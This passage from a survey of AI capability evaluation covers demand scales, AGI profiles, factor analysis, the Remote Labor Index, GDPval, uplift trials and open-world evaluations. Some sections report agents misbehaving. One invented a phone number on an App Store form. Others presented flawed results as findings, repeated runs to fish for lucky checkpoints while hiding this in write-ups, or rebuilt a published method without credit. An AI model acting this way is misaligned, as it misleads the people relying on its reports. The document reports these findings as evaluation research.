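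| GSM8K | 2 for quantitative, 1 for logical and 0 for inductive reasoning | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Hard, otherwise similar | 61.8% |
| GPQA | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | Around 4, and sometimes 5, on some reasoning scales | 13.3% |

The model's abilities are far above what GSM8K requires, so even if its quantitative reasoning fell from 4.5 to 3, its score would barely change. The score would drop sharply if that ability fell to 1, below the 2 that GSM8K questions typically require. The model scores slightly lower on GPQA than on OlymMATH Easy because it lacks the scientific knowledge GPQA requires, so someone who treated GPQA as a pure reasoning test would underestimate the model's reasoning.

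The same ratings can show whether a benchmark measures what its designers intended. Zhou and colleagues looked for a wide range of demands on the intended abilities and low demands on everything else. None of the 20 benchmarks met both conditions. For instance, the designers of MedCalcBench wanted to test medical calculation, but its demands were both substantial and varied only on the attention scale, which includes finding the relevant details in a text.

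### Predicting success on new questions

For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to estimate the chance of success from a question's ratings. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen question the model answered correctly had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen one it got wrong. A perfect predictor scores 1, while using the model's average accuracy as the prediction for every question scores 0.5, because ties count as half.

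| Method | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings on the scales | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Language model trained on the text of the questions | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Simple numerical summary of the words in each question | 0.81 | 0.74 |

When the researchers held back whole benchmarks, the predictor using the ratings scored 0.75, and the other methods lost much more accuracy. Its predicted chances of success differed from actual success rates by about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 points on new benchmarks. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training the predictor took four seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the language model.

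The score of 0.75 matters most to a company considering an unfamiliar use. It is well above chance, but the predictor still puts about a quarter of question pairs in the wrong order. The company could use the predictor to decide which model to send each request to, but would still have to test the models on its own work.

Estimates of strong models' abilities are also less certain than they look. There are few questions at level 5 or above, so Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at level 20 and give this assumption half the weight when fitting each curve. If a model still solves most questions at level 5, its estimated ability depends heavily on that assumption. The strongest model they tested, OpenAI's o1, already answered 84% of the questions correctly, and current models are much stronger. The ADeLe Team, which developed the method, has asked other researchers to help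 extend it.

Zhou and colleagues describe their scales as ratio scales, on which level 4 would be twice level 2. Their predictions don't test this claim because they come from a random forest, which only sorts questions by thresholds, such as whether a demand is above level 3. It would make the same predictions if every level were squared.

Their results do not show that models have 18 separate abilities, either. Two pairs of scales have correlations above 0.8, and the preprint reports that six of the scales predicted success almost as well as the full set. The number of scales depends partly on how detailed an explanation researchers want. *Scales++* (2025), for example, is a method for choosing small sets of questions to make testing cheaper, and it uses 16 of the scales.

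### A profile based on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from more than a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests vary together. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones.

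Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each a maximum of 10 points, so the total is a percentage.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
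| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, gives the same two totals. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so neither score describes the best current systems.

The definition specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. One speed task is to draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds. Evaluators can use whatever tests are best at the time, which protects the measure from saturation and contamination. But different evaluators may then give the same system different scores, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave readers to decide whether an evaluator's judgment is reasonable.

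GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the memory result to amnesia, because the model has to learn the context again in every interaction. Developers can work around this by giving the model a long record of earlier work to read, or a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and say they are expensive and fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. Someone who only wants the work done might still give credit for a workaround that succeeds. That person would use a low memory score mainly to decide which longer tasks to test.

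The total score is harder to defend than the profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that averaging lets a great strength make up for a missing ability. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to weighting all abilities equally, because a system that scored 90% for speed would gain nine points even if it could store no memories.

One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. GPT-4 and GPT-5 each have a zero for storing memories, so both would score zero overall, and the total would show none of the progress between them. A compromise that averages over a range of stricter and more lenient rules gives GPT-5 about 24%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights would be reasonable and that their total could mislead, and recommend reporting the whole profile.

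Zhou and colleagues disagree with this approach more fundamentally. They argue in a preprint that working memory and processing speed are meaningful for people but tell us little about AI systems. These two abilities account for a fifth of the total in the Hendrycks definition. A profile borrowed from psychology makes it easier to compare a system with a person, but its categories may not fit a machine's abilities.

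In 2025, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a third profile, the AI Capability Indicators. It describes AI on nine scales, including language, problem solving, vision and robotics, each with five levels that lead up to human abilities. Experts assign these levels, according to the ADeLe Team, whereas Zhou and colleagues calculate theirs from models' answers. The ADeLe Team considers its own method more robust but the OECD's simpler one a useful complement, especially for policymakers. Expert judgment can also cover robots and other systems that don't take written tests. However, expert-assigned levels don't come with predictions that new tests could prove wrong.

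### How factor analysis counts abilities

All three profiles start with a list of abilities that people wrote. Factor analysis works in the other direction. It starts with a table of test scores and looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. With one factor, the model is

score = λ × f + remainder

Here f is a system's level on the factor, and the loading λ is how strongly a benchmark depends on that factor. The remainder is whatever affects that benchmark alone. Researchers first rescale the scores so that every benchmark has the same average and spread.

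If a single factor explains everything two benchmarks have in common, the correlation between them should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 would give a correlation of 0.72. If both benchmarks test programming and their actual correlation is 0.90, they probably have something else in common, and a second factor for programming would fit the data better.

Extra factors always improve the fit a little, so researchers need a rule for when to stop adding them. One common rule is to generate random tables of the same size and keep a factor only if it explains more variation than the corresponding factor in 95% of those tables. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, points out that the number of factors depends on the rule as well as the data, and reviews several earlier studies that found different numbers.

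| Study | Language models | Tests | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | 1 |
| Maimon and colleagues (2026) | 60 | 44 | 8 |
| Zhu (2026) | 96 | 12 | 1 |

Epoch AI found two dimensions in 2025 using principal component analysis, a similar method. Its researcher Greg Burnham called the first general capability and the second "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. The ADeLe Team notes that Burnham used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, which limits the other dimensions he could have found.

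The ADeLe Team argues that factor analysis suits people better than AI. The human population changes slowly, and psychologists spent decades assembling a varied set of tests, whereas developers replace AI models every few months. Factor analysis also detects only differences within the group it examines. If every model can read well, or none can store memories, that ability doesn't vary and so can't appear as a factor.

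This also explains how models can look both one-dimensional and uneven. Suppose every model is much better at science questions than at visual puzzles, and newer models are better at both. Factor analysis of the models alone would find one factor. Adding people to the analysis would reveal a second, because people have the opposite strengths.

### Whether the main factor is only size or age

Kearns examined what the dominant factor represents. Larger language models do better on nearly all tests, so a factor analysis that ignores size can find a "general ability" that mostly reflects the number of parameters. In Kearns's data, from a public leaderboard of openly available models, a single factor explained 72% of the variation that the tests had in common. Zhu reports that the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted.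 Size therefore explained some of the agreement between tests but left much of it unexplained.

Kearns proposed a "structured capabilities" model, in which an AI system's size affects several abilities, and those abilities, along with measurement error, determine its scores. The model fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis and did not produce the dominant factor. It was also more accurate than a rival method based on scaling laws at predicting scores on tests that had not been used to fit it.

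General ability may still be real. Larger models may do better on every test because they are more capable in general, or because size improves many separate abilities at once, and we can't tell which from the correlations.

Zhu ran two tests on data from a July 2026 leaderboard with 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks represent paid professional work or tool use over many steps. Companies had not published the sizes of most of these models, so Zhu used release dates instead.

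In the structural test, the four work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. Even after Zhu removed the part of each score that release date predicted, only one factor passed the comparison with random tables. In a three-factor analysis, this adjustment cut the first factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, but with so few models the drop could be due to chance.

In the predictive test, Zhu hid one work benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was larger than chance would normally produce, but the average did better when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. Three factors also did better than the average for seven of the other eight benchmarks, so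 the extra information was not specific to professional work.

The two tests give different results because they set different standards. With 96 models, a second factor must explain about 13% of all variation to stand out from random data. The actual second factor explained about 8%, which can still improve predictions slightly. Zhu's results suggest that a company choosing among models would lose little by relying on one index, but might lose more if it cared about one particular kind of task.

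### A version of the ECI with four axes

In August 2026, researchers rebuilt the ECI with four abilities instead of one and included groups of people as test-takers, from average adults to committees of experts. Their formula can be written as

expected score = g + (1 − g)/(1 + exp(−(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + a₃C₃ + a₄C₄ − D)))

where g is the score from guessing, C₁ to C₄ are a test-taker's four abilities, a₁ to a₄ are the weights a benchmark gives them, and D is its difficulty.

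An example with two abilities shows how a profile solves the problem of people and models having opposite strengths. Suppose a person has an ability of 3 for puzzles and 0 for science, while a model has 1 for puzzles and 3 for science. A puzzle test and a science test each have a difficulty of 2, give a weight of 1 to the relevant ability, and can't be passed by guessing. The person should score 73% on the puzzle test and 12% on the science test, and the model should score 27% and 73%.

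The researchers named the four axes after the benchmarks that depended on each most purely:

- fluid intelligence, from abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI
- scientific knowledge and reasoning, from tests such as GPQA
- agentic capabilities, from long tasks such as SWE-bench Pro
- "legacy QA", from older question-and-answer tests

The four-axis version predicted held-out scores much better than a one-axis version did. It placed the leading models above every human group in science, but below experts in fluid intelligence. The fluid intelligence comparison predates GPT-6 Astra, which in September needed fewer moves than the human baseline on nearly every level of ARC-AGI-3, so the gap may since have narrowed or closed.

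The count of four is uncertain. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the average test-taker had about six scores. Without further assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced two different sets of axes. To get a single set, the researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that each new model in a family tends to improve on the last. All ten runs then agreed on the axes, but four of the runs placed the human groups differently. The "legacy QA" axis may reflect the age of the tests more than any ability, because nobody had run the tests that define it on recent models.

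The formula also adds the abilities together, so a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another, as in the total that Hendrycks and colleagues calculate. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but they couldn't compute a stable solution.

### What would settle the question

One scale is not enough to compare people with the AI systems tested so far, because each group has beaten the other on some tests. It is still unclear whether AI systems differ from one another in one way or several. To settle this, researchers would have to specify two statistical models in advance, one that gives each system a single score and one that gives it a profile of several abilities, then use both to predict how new systems do on new kinds of task. The abilities would be more than a convenient description if the profile predicted results clearly better,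 and did so again with a different set of systems. If the single score predicted results just as well, even among systems of similar size and age, the extra abilities would add nothing to the prediction.

Zhu identifies two tests that are still missing. The first would hide all four work benchmarks at once, because in the existing test each could be predicted partly from the other three. The second would compare the predictions with performance on realistic professional tasks outside the leaderboard.

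Training experiments would provide stronger evidence. Researchers could take several copies of a model, train each on a different ability, and measure what else improves. If training in mathematics improved only mathematics and closely related skills, a single capability would explain the results poorly. Similar gains across nearly all abilities would instead make it hard to defend the view that abilities are separate.

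Zhou and colleagues have some evidence of this kind. The models' knowledge depended mostly on their size, while models trained to reason at length were better at quantitative and logical reasoning, even with only 7 billion parameters. A small model can reason well and still know relatively little. This seems to conflict with Desai and colleagues' finding that reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models in much the same way. But most benchmarks test both, so their rankings could agree even if the abilities are separate. The models Zhou and colleagues compared differed in several ways, so a controlled experiment is still needed.

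### Publishing results question by question

Zhou and colleagues' method requires data on how each model answered each question, but developers usually publish only an average. Researchers who work from published averages, as Zhu and the builders of the four-axis ECI did, have to treat a whole benchmark as if it were one question. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes that evaluators routinely publish the questions, the test conditions, the models' responses and the score for each response. To show that this is practical, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

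They used the archive to examine bAbI Task 15, a set of simple deduction questions. In a typical question, wolves are afraid of mice, Emily is a wolf, and the model must name what Emily is afraid of. Factor analysis grouped the questions largely by their answers, which shouldn't matter if the test measures only deduction. All the questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and nearly all those with the answer "wolf" fell into another. The models' scores therefore depended partly on which animals they tended to name, which an average score would have hidden.

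On MMLU-Pro, the same kind of analysis found four factors that seemed to reflect ways of thinking, such as multi-step calculation or recalling facts, more than school subjects. GPT-5 suggested labels for the factors and the researchers revised them, so they are an interpretation. As the researchers had expected, scores on the calculation questions tracked scores on two other difficult tests of formal reasoning more closely than scores on the recall questions did.

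Because publishing questions could make contamination worse, the proposal allows evaluators to hold some back, give access only to approved researchers, or wait for a fixed period before publishing. Another argument in the proposal is that developers can remove test questions from their training data more easily if they know what the questions are, though this helps only if developers want to remove them.

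Evaluators could also publish a table showing which questions each model got right, with the questions numbered but not shown. That would be enough for factor analysis and would reveal little that a model could memorise. But outsiders couldn't rate what the questions demand, as Zhou and colleagues do, or discover that a group of questions had the same animal as the answer.

Each evaluator has a modest amount of work to do, because the responses already exist once a test has finished. The work is mostly converting them to a common format and checking them. Combining data from many organisations takes more work, and so does filling gaps in the data. In OpenEval, some datasets have responses from 252 models and others from only 11, which is far too few to count abilities reliably.

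## The view that only real work counts

Some researchers think evaluation should start with Zhu's missing test, which would compare leaderboard scores with realistic professional work. They care about efficacy, how much useful work a system gets done under ordinary conditions. A benchmark score is at best a forecast of efficacy, so they would rather give the system real work and see whether anyone accepts the result.

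The main reason for this view is that AI keeps overtaking people on benchmarks while its economic impact seems to grow more slowly, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observe in *We tried to automate Epoch*. They suggest that benchmark designers often want to compare new models with old ones, not with people, and prefer tasks a program can grade. Developers also sometimes train models towards the tests.

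Judging AI systems by real work doesn't necessarily move the goalposts, since OpenAI's charter already defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work. But anyone who uses this standard has to say which work counts, because the same model can do well on one selection of professional tasks and fail almost completely on another.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project includes a client's brief, the input files and the finished work of a paid professional. An AI system receives the brief and the files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work to be at least as good.

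In one project, a client wanted a 3D model and realistic images of an existing engagement ring with a differently cut stone. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a much better ring than earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone looked unprofessional, and a client would not have accepted the work as finished.

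The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that built the index with Scale Labs, published the first four results below. The last two come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at the index's release (October 2025) | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% each |
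| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 41.3% |

These rates correspond to 6 of the 240 projects in October 2025 and 99 in November 2026. The standard error of the latest score is about 3 percentage points, so chance can't explain the rise.

The test conditions changed too, however. For the tests of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it was satisfied or the money ran out. Some of the improvement over earlier scores therefore came from better elicitation. But those three models had much the same set-up, and Fable 5 still completed about two and a half times as many projects as GPT-5.5. (Fable 5 did have a larger budget, $150 per project instead of $50, because it costs more to run.)

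Human evaluators are expensive, so the Center for AI Safety also built an automated judge, an AI agent that opens both pieces of work and decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The designers adjusted its strictness until it matched the human verdicts on four earlier models. On newer models it was far too lenient, accepting 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work instead of 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's instead of 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This fits Hardt's argument that a measure can rank systems reliably even when its scores mean little.

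A project from the same tests shows why judging is difficult. A client had asked for a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but the picture came from an image generator, and the actual 3D model was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it. Current AI agents are weak at operating such programs, so the automated judge shares some weaknesses with the systems it grades.

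### Office work and software changes

OpenAI's GDPval compares AI work with a professional's in much the same way. It covers 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and financial analysts, in the sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced people from each occupation wrote the tasks, and others compare the results without knowing which are the AI's. When OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 did so in 83.0%.

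GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval but only 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index (RLI). Both tests set professional work and have people compare the results with a professional's, so the difference must come largely from the choice of tasks. GDPval tasks come with the background information the system needs, and most call for a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. Many RLI projects require long work in design, video or audio software. It would be misleading to quote either figure as the share of "real work" that GPT-5.2 could do.

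In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object to choosing occupations by their share of the economy. They argue that many everyday tasks don't justify the price of the best models, so a measure of frontier progress should concentrate on fields where those models will have the most effect. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and omits government and property. That choice makes sense for tracking the most valuable uses of AI, but readers would learn little from the results about AI in an ordinary office.

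GDPval scores also depend on who does the grading. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often quote GDPval-AA, a version in which a language model replaces the expert graders. OpenAI found that its own automated grader agreed with experts about 5 percentage points less often than experts agreed with one another.

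In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, a software benchmark that grades a code change on whether the project's maintainers would accept it. SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, gives credit for any change that passes hidden tests. A change can pass every test and still be unacceptable to maintainers, for instance because it repeats existing code or makes later changes harder. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode, the highest result in Anthropic's comparison.

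In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own employees' work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a list of requirements that Epoch AI would apply to an employee. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back their work on every task.

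Hong and colleagues explain that models scoring 65% may have met the easier requirements, so the score does not mean that they were 65% of the way to replacing the employee. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran a small experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Such a report could be otherwise excellent and still be worthless until someone noticed the mistake.

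Epoch AI repeated the trial in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two that scored highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

This result excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch AI had removed from the October trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates that work. As with new versions of ARC-AGI, low scores are guaranteed if evaluators keep only the tasks that AI can't do. A record of which tasks they removed, and when, would show AI's progress.

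| Measure | Standard for success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Evaluators judge the work at least as good as a paid professional's | 41.3% of projects (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| GDPval | Experts in the occupation judge the work at least as good as a professional's | 83.0% of comparisons (GPT-5.4, March 2026) |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | A maintainer would merge the change | 49.1% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
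| Epoch AI's staff tasks | Epoch AI would accept the work from an employee | None of six models (November 2026) |

### Uplift studies of programmers

All four measures test whether AI can do a job alone, but most people use AI as a tool. An uplift study measures how much better or faster people work with an AI system than without it or with a different one. Researchers assign the tool at random, because people who choose to use AI may differ from those who don't, and may use it on easier tasks.

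METR ran the best-known trial between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took about a fifth longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The programmers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterward they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

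The wide interval leaves the size of the slowdown uncertain, and the trial covered only people working on code they already understood, with AI tools that are now obsolete. The participants' mistaken belief that AI had sped them up remains more useful as evidence than the slowdown itself. If experienced programmers can get even the direction of the effect wrong, employees' estimates of how much AI helps them are a weak substitute for timing the work.

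METR began a larger trial in August 2025. By November it had about 40 programmers and 300 tasks, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). With AI, programmers who had also taken part in the first trial now seemed to finish tasks 18% faster (with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and new recruits 4% faster (from 15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include the possibility that AI had no effect.

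METR doesn't trust these estimates. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains that more and more programmers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who was willing to take part. Some participants didn't submit tasks on which they expected AI to help a lot. Suppose a programmer's tasks are all the same length, and AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. If the programmer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will find no uplift, although AI would save a quarter of the time across all the tasks.

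Timing tasks has also become harder because some programmers now run several AI agents at once. If three tasks run side by side and all finish after an hour, each has taken an hour, but the programmer has completed three tasks in the time one used to take. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) lists other approaches the organisation might try, such as automatically analysing records of what coding agents did.

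### A trial that compares two models

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of these problems. Every participant tried to speed up the same script for fine-tuning a model (giving it further training). METR randomly assigned each person Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and allowed eight hours of active human work. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a reported speed-up of 1.8 times.

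Nobody had to work without AI or got to choose an easier task for one model. Counting only active human time also accounts for periods when the agent works unattended. But the 1.8 figure is a ratio between two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people worked than they would have alone. If Opus 4.6 itself made a person 1.5 times as fast, Fable 5 would make them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 slowed people down slightly, the speedup from Fable 5 over working alone would be below 1.8.

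A computer could also measure the task's outcome, the script's running time. An improvement on such a task may not carry over to choosing what to research or deciding whether an experiment is convincing. The researchers presented the pilot mainly as a trial of the method.

### Evidence from inside a company

Companies can supply data on far more work than a trial can, but without random assignment it is harder to tell what caused a change. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implied that coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive. The productivity gain is much smaller than the increase in code because people do more of whatever becomes easier. The extra code could include many experiments that weren't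 worth running when each took a day to program.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It based this estimate on eleven weeks of research between August and October 2026, in which it reviewed data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

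That attribution is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. The estimate also depends on benchmarks, because METR measured faster research by faster growth in test scores. If those scores are weak evidence about open-ended work, the estimated acceleration is too.

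### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues propose open-world evaluations, in which evaluators give an AI system one long, messy task in a realistic setting and study in detail what it does. The task would take a person days or weeks and often involves live services or users. People are sometimes allowed to help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. Evaluators read through the logs of the system's actions instead of relying on one score.

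They argue that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. Scores can be too high because developers can train models to do any task that is specified precisely enough to grade automatically. They can be too low when an agent fails because a website's check for human users blocks it, or because the benchmark's budget is too small. Having Claude agents build a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run) that could handle the Linux kernel cost about $20,000. That is too expensive to repeat hundreds of times, but a single success is enough to show that the system can do the task.

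In their first evaluation, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Programming was the smaller part of the job. The agent also had to sign the app digitally, publish a privacy policy, complete Apple's forms and get the app through review.

The agent succeeded, and the app went on sale to the public. It needed one piece of help that a more capable agent would not have needed, because it forgot where it had stored some login details. The run cost about $1,000, of which only $25 went on developing the app and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. At one point, without being asked, the agent changed its method to use fewer tokens.

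The logs also showed that the agent had invented a phone number for the review form. A benchmark that gave one point for a published app would not have recorded this, though a company would want to know that an agent acting in its name makes up contact details. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about their results four weeks before announcing them, because agents might soon submit apps in large numbers.

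One success doesn't show how often the agent would succeed. If it had a 20% chance each time, about a fifth of evaluators who tried it once would report a success. Human help also makes the result harder to interpret. Kapoor and colleagues recommend recording every intervention, defining in advance what ability the task should measure, publishing the logs and reporting the cost. These steps would help readers check a result, but they can't make single runs of different models comparable.

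Other evaluations of this kind have had less favourable results. In Project Vend, Anthropic had Claude run a small shop with real customers, stock and money, but Claude failed to make a profit, according to *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, a summary of expert interviews by the UK's AI Security Institute. Kapoor and colleagues conclude from a survey of such projects that agents can stay on course through long programming tasks but are much less dependable at using a computer through its screen.

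### Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

All these designs matter most if skill at checkable tasks is a poor guide to skill at open-ended ones. It might be, because reinforcement learning can easily reward a correct answer or a program that runs, but not a good business strategy, whose effects may take years to appear and may have several causes. If training mostly strengthens what developers can check, benchmark scores could rise much faster than general usefulness.

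In November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They still expect AI capabilities to improve quickly, but think the speed of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change.

Some of the best evidence for a gap comes from METR. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but did significantly worse on challenges that required strategic judgment or anticipating an opponent. The judgment tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November support this. In one, models designed new tests of AI. METR's employees rated the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In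 another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR's staff design AI tests professionally, so their verdict is informed, but it is one organisation's view of what would be useful to it. A human baseline would help in interpreting the result. The models' complete failure would be striking if METR's staff found half the designs submitted by competent outside researchers useful, but it would mean much less if they rejected nearly all of those too.

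Epoch AI tested models' ability to do AI research by asking them to rediscover a result they had not seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 were each given a strong existing training method and had to invent a better one, with 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and without internet access. Epoch AI then compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

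On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the lucky results. After Epoch AI corrected for both, 15% remained, apparently from techniques the model had already learned. Fable 5 made no real improvement. It described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training), but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention its own repeated runs.

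Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they no longer had to find the idea. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without saying where the method came from. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original paper, which suggests that carrying out a research idea was difficult even for models that already knew it.

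The comparison was severe because Epoch AI chose a human project that had worked. Most research ideas fail, and many capable researchers with the same computing budget would not have invented anything as good as SDPO. The 15% therefore shows how far GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of one successful paper, not of a typical researcher. The misleading write-ups are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use the models for research, because a person has to check everything.

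A July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, reported in MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026), supports the same conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the central questions of two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original researchers graded the work and clearly rejected it, with scores of 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. A second model failed in similar ways.

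Two projects are a very small sample. An agent that succeeds at half of such projects would fail both a quarter of the time. The graders also knew their own solutions to the same questions, which may have made them harder to satisfy. But Kirgis and colleagues traced the failures to specific causes, including a poor sense of what was worth publishing and a reluctance to abandon approaches that weren't working.

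These causes resemble failures in the other tests. GPT-6 Astra mistook a flaw in its set-up for a discovery, and the Center for AI Safety found that agents overrated their own freelance work until a second agent criticised it. In open-ended tasks, agents have to notice their own mistakes without the failed tests that reveal them in checkable tasks, and this seems to be where skill carries over least.

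### Evidence that open-ended work is improving

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that people confuse AI being worse at open-ended work with AI not improving at it. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. He argues that checkability is a matter of degree, so existing training methods still work on these tasks but take longer, and some skill carries over from easier-to-check tasks.

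One of Todd's examples is a Redwood Research benchmark of more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models score each argument, and Redwood, a non-profit, compares the scores. Models have improved steadily for three years, and if the trend since 2023 continues, they would match the experts in the first half of 2028. This is compatible with METR's finding that models still do worse than people at scoring arguments, because METR measured how well models do and Todd is describing how they have improved.

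Todd also cites realistic legal tasks from the company Harvey. GPT-5.4 completed none of them in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Another benchmark measures research taste by having a model design experiments to improve an outcome, such as another model's score after extra training. A model with better taste needs less computation to reach the same result. Scores on this benchmark began rising faster around the start of 2026.

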